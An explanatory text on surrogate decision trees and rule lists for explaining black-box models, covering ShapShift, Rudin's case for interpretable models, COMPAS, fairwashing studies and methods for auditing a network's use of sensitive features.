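A tree with ten leaves can't reproduce everything a network does, and what it leaves out depends on how the algorithm scores its splits. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses surrogate trees to explain why a network's average prediction changes when its inputs change. For example, a bank's approval rate may rise from one year to the next even though its network is the same. The explanation might be that fewer of the employed applicants now earn under $50,000.

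Each test in the tree has a probability of sending an input one way, and these probabilities differ between the two years. ShapShift uses Shapley values to divide the change in the average prediction among these differences. Part of the change may be left over, because the network's average output within a leaf can also change. Suppose one leaf contains renters, whom the network approves 20% of the time, and homeowners, whom it approves 80% of the time, but the tree doesn't test for home ownership. If the share of homeowners in the leaf rises from a half to three quarters, the leaf's approval rate rises from 50% to 65%, and no test accounts for the increase.

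For a network that predicts diabetes, Bewley and colleagues compared people with a low risk from family history to people with a high risk. The average prediction was 0.083 higher in the second group. A ten-leaf tree grown in the usual way, to match the network's outputs, left 73% of this difference unexplained. They then grew a tree with a rule that favours splits whose leaves have similar average outputs in both groups:

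$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{\ell} \big(P(\ell) + Q(\ell)\big)\,\big|\mathbb{E}_P[h \mid \ell] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h \mid \ell]\big|,$$

where P(ℓ) and Q(ℓ) are the shares of the two groups that reach leaf ℓ, and the other two terms are the network's average outputs there. With this rule, a tree of the same size left only 8.1% unexplained. On a set of credit data, the improvement was moderate. In 250 comparisons of American census data between different states and years, trees with eight leaves left less than 6% of the change in a network's predictions unexplained on average.

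The ordinary tree's poor result is less surprising given that a surrogate with 95% fidelity in each group can still misstate the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions by ten percentage points. That is more than the entire difference in the diabetes example.

The new rule has the opposite weakness. A leaf in which the network predicts "yes" for half the people counts as perfect as long as that share is the same in both groups. The resulting tree may explain the change in the average very well but be nearly useless for predicting the network's output for one patient. A hospital that wants to do both may be better off with two short trees than one long one.

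## Whether a surrogate should be relied on when decisions matter

A misleading surrogate does little harm if a researcher is only curious about a network, but it can do a lot if a hospital uses it to approve a network for patients or a judge uses it to decide how far to trust a risk score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that in such cases people should not rely on surrogates, but should build a model they can read and use it to make the decisions.

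She uses "black box" to mean a function that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. Her main argument is that an explanation that always agreed with the black box would be the same function, so nobody would need the black box, but one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. People who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the black box either. She adds that a surrogate may use completely different features from the black box even when their predictions are nearly identical.

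She also argues that readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes when the data is a table of meaningful features, such as age and number of past arrests.

Another of her reasons is that judges often know things that a model does not use. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the model would know to consider that seriousness separately. A surrogate is a poor substitute here because, if it left out a feature that the score did use, the judge might count that feature twice.

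### Agreeing always or only sometimes

The first half of the dilemma holds only if the exact explanation is short. The forest-cover tree agrees with its network on all the data used to build it, but with 7.6 million nodes it is too large for anyone to read. Short exact explanations do sometimes exist. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that turns a random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree that computes the same function, although the search is NP-hard. If that tree is short, the owner should use it in place of the ensemble, as Rudin says. But someone whom the ensemble refused last year can still use the tree to find out why.

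A version of the dilemma also applies to imperfect surrogates. A surrogate g can only lose a correct answer where it disagrees with the network h, so

$$\text{accuracy}(g) \ge \text{accuracy}(h) - \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(g)\big).$$

A surrogate with 99% fidelity disagrees with the network on 1% of cases, so it is at most one percentage point less accurate. A hospital could use it to make the decisions with little loss of accuracy, though one point can still matter, for instance if the extra errors are missed cancers. The case for keeping the network therefore weakens as the surrogate's fidelity rises. By the same reasoning, if every readable model is at least ten points less accurate than the network, no readable surrogate can have more than 90% fidelity.

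The second half of the dilemma is too strong if it is about outputs, because anyone who has both models can check whether they agree on a given case. That check can't show whether the models agree for the same reason, so the concern that they may use different features is more serious.

Rudin's example is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS. Because the linear model depended on race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear surrogate could give weight to race merely because race is correlated with the nonlinear part it can't fit. The surrogate therefore leaves open whether COMPAS itself depends on race. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would have no downside and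 would prevent some of these mistakes.

A hybrid model is a middle course between replacing a network and explaining it. In the hybrid models that Vidal and Ferry survey, a readable part such as a rule list decides the cases in one region, and a black box decides the rest. In the *ReasonX* experiment described earlier, a three-level tree met the strictest fidelity requirement for 70% of people. If the tree made the decisions for those people, its paths would be the real reasons for those decisions, while the black box would still decide for the other 30%.

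### How accurate readable models are

Rudin's best-known evidence is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:              arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:  arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:           arrest
else:                                         no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best possible rule list, found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. Their error rates there are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. This is a strong argument against paying for a secret score, but it has little bearing on neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as readable if its owner published it.

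Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. She reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and a readable model by her team won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

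Rudin worked on all of these models, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The results in earlier sections don't settle the matter. Craven and Shavlik's networks beat C4.5 trees on all four datasets, but C4.5 is an old greedy algorithm, and Rudin rightly objects to judging readable models by such methods. A network also beat a linear model on Eshbaugh's insurance data, but a short tree or another readable model might have done better than the linear one.

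The answer probably differs from one dataset to the next, which makes one of Rudin's policy proposals attractive. She would require any organisation that introduces a black box for important decisions to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A company could put little effort into the readable models, but outsiders with access to the data could then show that a better one exists. Her stronger proposal would forbid a black box if a readable model performs equally well.

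Rudin also has a theory for why we can expect accurate readable models. If the data allows many different models to be almost equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple. If the theory is right, readable models should do relatively well where outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending, and worse where a network is nearly always right. The handwritten digits fit this pattern, since Frosst and Hinton's best soft tree made far more mistakes than the network.

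For images, Rudin points to networks with an added layer of prototypes. During training, this layer picks out parts of the training images, such as the head of a certain species of bird. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how similar its parts are to the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. However, a reader can follow only the last step, seeing that the network matched a bird's throat to a stored throat but not how the earlier layers produced that match.

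No readable model comes close to a large language model at text tasks such as translation. This is a good reason to keep using the network, but not a reason to explain it with a global surrogate. By the inequality above, if every readable model is much less accurate than the network on a classification task, every readable surrogate must often disagree with the network.

### Leaving out the feature that people object to

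A surrogate can use the wrong feature by accident, as in the hospital tree that tests for retirement instead of age. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) studies what happens when someone chooses the features to win people's trust.

They first prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. If two features are always equal, the explanation can name one while the black box uses the other, and their predictions will match in every case that occurs.

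Real features are rarely equal, so a second theorem covers imperfect correlations. Suppose people object to the use of race, and define three quantities:

- e is the share of cases on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the black box.
- r is the share on which the best model without race disagrees with the black box.
- a is the extra disagreement that results from keeping race out of an explanation of that second model.

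Then there is an explanation without race that disagrees with the black box on at most

$$e + 2r + a$$

of cases. The value of r is small if the other features together reveal enough about race, and a should be near zero because the second model doesn't use race anyway. With e and r at 1% and a at zero, an explanation that never mentions race can have at least 97% fidelity.

To test how people react, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past jail terms and failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted.

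The model was itself a two-level decision set, so the researchers could show it to some students and test whether people who saw its workings would trust it. To generate the explanations, they modified MUSE, the method for two-level sets described earlier, to exclude rules with forbidden features and favor rules with desired ones.

Of the students, 41 saw either the model or one of three explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

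| Shown to the student | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help.

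Fidelity would not have helped the students either. The explanation that included race had a fidelity only 0.7 percentage points higher than the one that 88% of students accepted, a difference of about 56 defendants in a test set of about 8,000.

The experiment used a rule set instead of a neural network, but the theorems apply to any model. It is less certain that the trust rates would hold in other settings, because the students made no real decisions and were told in the question that the explanation came from state-of-the-art machine learning.

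In a follow-up, the six remaining students could use MUSE to explore the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish a rate, but the result makes sense, because a surrogate can reveal a model's use of race if readers are allowed to ask about it.

### Rule lists that make an unfair model look fair

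Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this kind of deception. They imagine a company that expects an audit and wants a surrogate that matches its unfair model but looks fairer. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K,$$

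where K is the number of rules and β sets how much fairness counts relative to fidelity. The program is a modified version of CORELS, the algorithm that found Rudin's three rules. It produces 50 rule lists for each setting, and the company can choose the most convenient one.

The main tests used random forests. On the Adult income data, the gap between men and women was 0.13 for the forest and 0.058 for the chosen rule list, which agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. On the Florida reoffending data, the gap between races was 0.17 for the forest and 0.080 for the rule list, but the list agreed with the forest on only 74.8% of defendants. An auditor shouldn't accept a surrogate with fidelity that low. Aïvodji and colleagues report that the search also works when the black box is a neural network.

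A surrogate can hide a gap in approval rates while disagreeing with the network on few applicants. Suppose a third of loan applicants are women, and the network approves them 13 percentage points less often than men. A surrogate can remove the gap by approving an additional 13% of the women. Those additional approvals are 4.3% of all applicants, so a surrogate with more than 95% fidelity can show no gap if a short enough set of rules can pick out those women.

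In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted logistic regressions to black boxes, including neural networks, on four datasets. The regressions were less than half as unfair as the black boxes, yet their fidelity stayed above 92% on the Adult data, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on the Florida data and 90% on the Taiwanese credit-card data.

The credit-card result means little because the network's gap there was only about three points. A surrogate that predicts "no default" for everyone also has no gap, and its fidelity is high if the network rarely predicts a default.

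In these experiments, a doctored surrogate's fidelity and unfairness were nearly the same on people the company hadn't seen, so testing it on new people would be unlikely to expose it. Retraining the black box doesn't reliably expose it either. One logistic regression, made to fit a neural network on the Adult data, had 95% fidelity to that network and between 93% and 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model.

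A better check is to measure how unfair the equally faithful surrogates are. If some show a large gap and others almost none, the fairness of any one surrogate is poor evidence about the network. An auditor can also compare a surrogate's fidelity between groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences can suggest fairwashing, although any imperfect surrogate may show some difference, as the honest tree for the law students did.

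The simplest defence against fairwashing is to count the network's favourable predictions for each group directly, instead of using a surrogate. An auditor can do this with the predictions and each person's group membership. Fairwashing works on people who see only the surrogate, or who trust it more than the predictions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

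### Fidelity to the network and truth about the data

Even a surrogate built in good faith can mislead someone who uses it to learn about the data. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, while a linear model fitted directly to the costs had 0.78.

A rough calculation shows that a fidelity of 0.92 to the network guarantees little about the surrogate's accuracy on the true costs. The network's R² of 0.87 means that its typical error is about 0.36 standard deviations of the true costs. The surrogate typically differs from the network by about 0.26 of these standard deviations, if the network's outputs vary slightly less than the costs do. In the worst case the two errors add up to 0.62, for an R² of about 0.61. If they were unrelated, R² would be about 0.80. The reported 0.67 is close to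 the worst case, so other datasets may well show a smaller loss of accuracy.

In Eshbaugh's results for Californian house prices, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in middle-income districts but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth, which was excluded from the training data. An auditor who checked the surrogate only on middle-income districts would not know that it barely describes the network's predictions for poor ones.

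This evidence comes from only three datasets, one of them artificial, and all the surrogates were linear. A tree could follow curves that a straight line misses, so the results don't show how much accuracy a tree would lose. But instead of relying on any surrogate, people who want to know what drives insurance costs should fit a readable model to the costs themselves.

### What an audit can take from a surrogate

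Rudin's advice is mainly for people choosing a model. A regulator often has to examine a network already in use, and a surrogate can help by suggesting what to test. Rudin concedes something like this when she describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. A tree that tests named features, such as whether the image contains text, might have exposed it, but one that tests single pixels probably wouldn't have.

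An auditor who can run the network could proceed as follows:

1. Fit several surrogates, let them use the sensitive features, and look for suspicious rules.
2. Take real cases that such a rule covers, change only the suspicious feature, and run the network on both versions.
3. If the output changes, count how many people the feature affects and by how much.
4. If the output never changes, look for a correlated feature that the rule may stand for, and test that one.

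If the network's output changes in the second step, the network uses the feature, no matter how poor the surrogate's fidelity is. Bastani and colleagues did something similar when they checked whether the odd pattern in the diabetes tree was also in the forest itself. The same test could show whether COMPAS uses race, but only someone with access to the score can run it.

The auditor must also check that the answers come from the model that makes the real decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes an attack in which a system detects an auditor's queries because they don't resemble its usual data, and answers them with a harmless model. Artificial patients like TREPAN's would be easy to detect. Realistic queries are harder to detect, and the auditor can compare the answers with the decisions on record.

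A surrogate can't prove that a network doesn't use a feature. The feature may be missing from the surrogate because the tree is too small to show its effect, because a correlated feature took its place, or because the company removed it.

Testing the network directly gives better evidence, but not proof. If changing the recorded race of 3,000 randomly chosen people never changes the network's answer, the auditor can be 95% confident that race alone matters for fewer than 0.1% of such people. It could still matter for everyone in some smaller group. To rule this out, the auditor needs a proof that covers every input, such as the check on a complete exact tree described earlier, or a network that doesn't receive race as an input. Even then, the network may use a postcode as a stand-in for race, so the auditor also has to compare its decisions across races.
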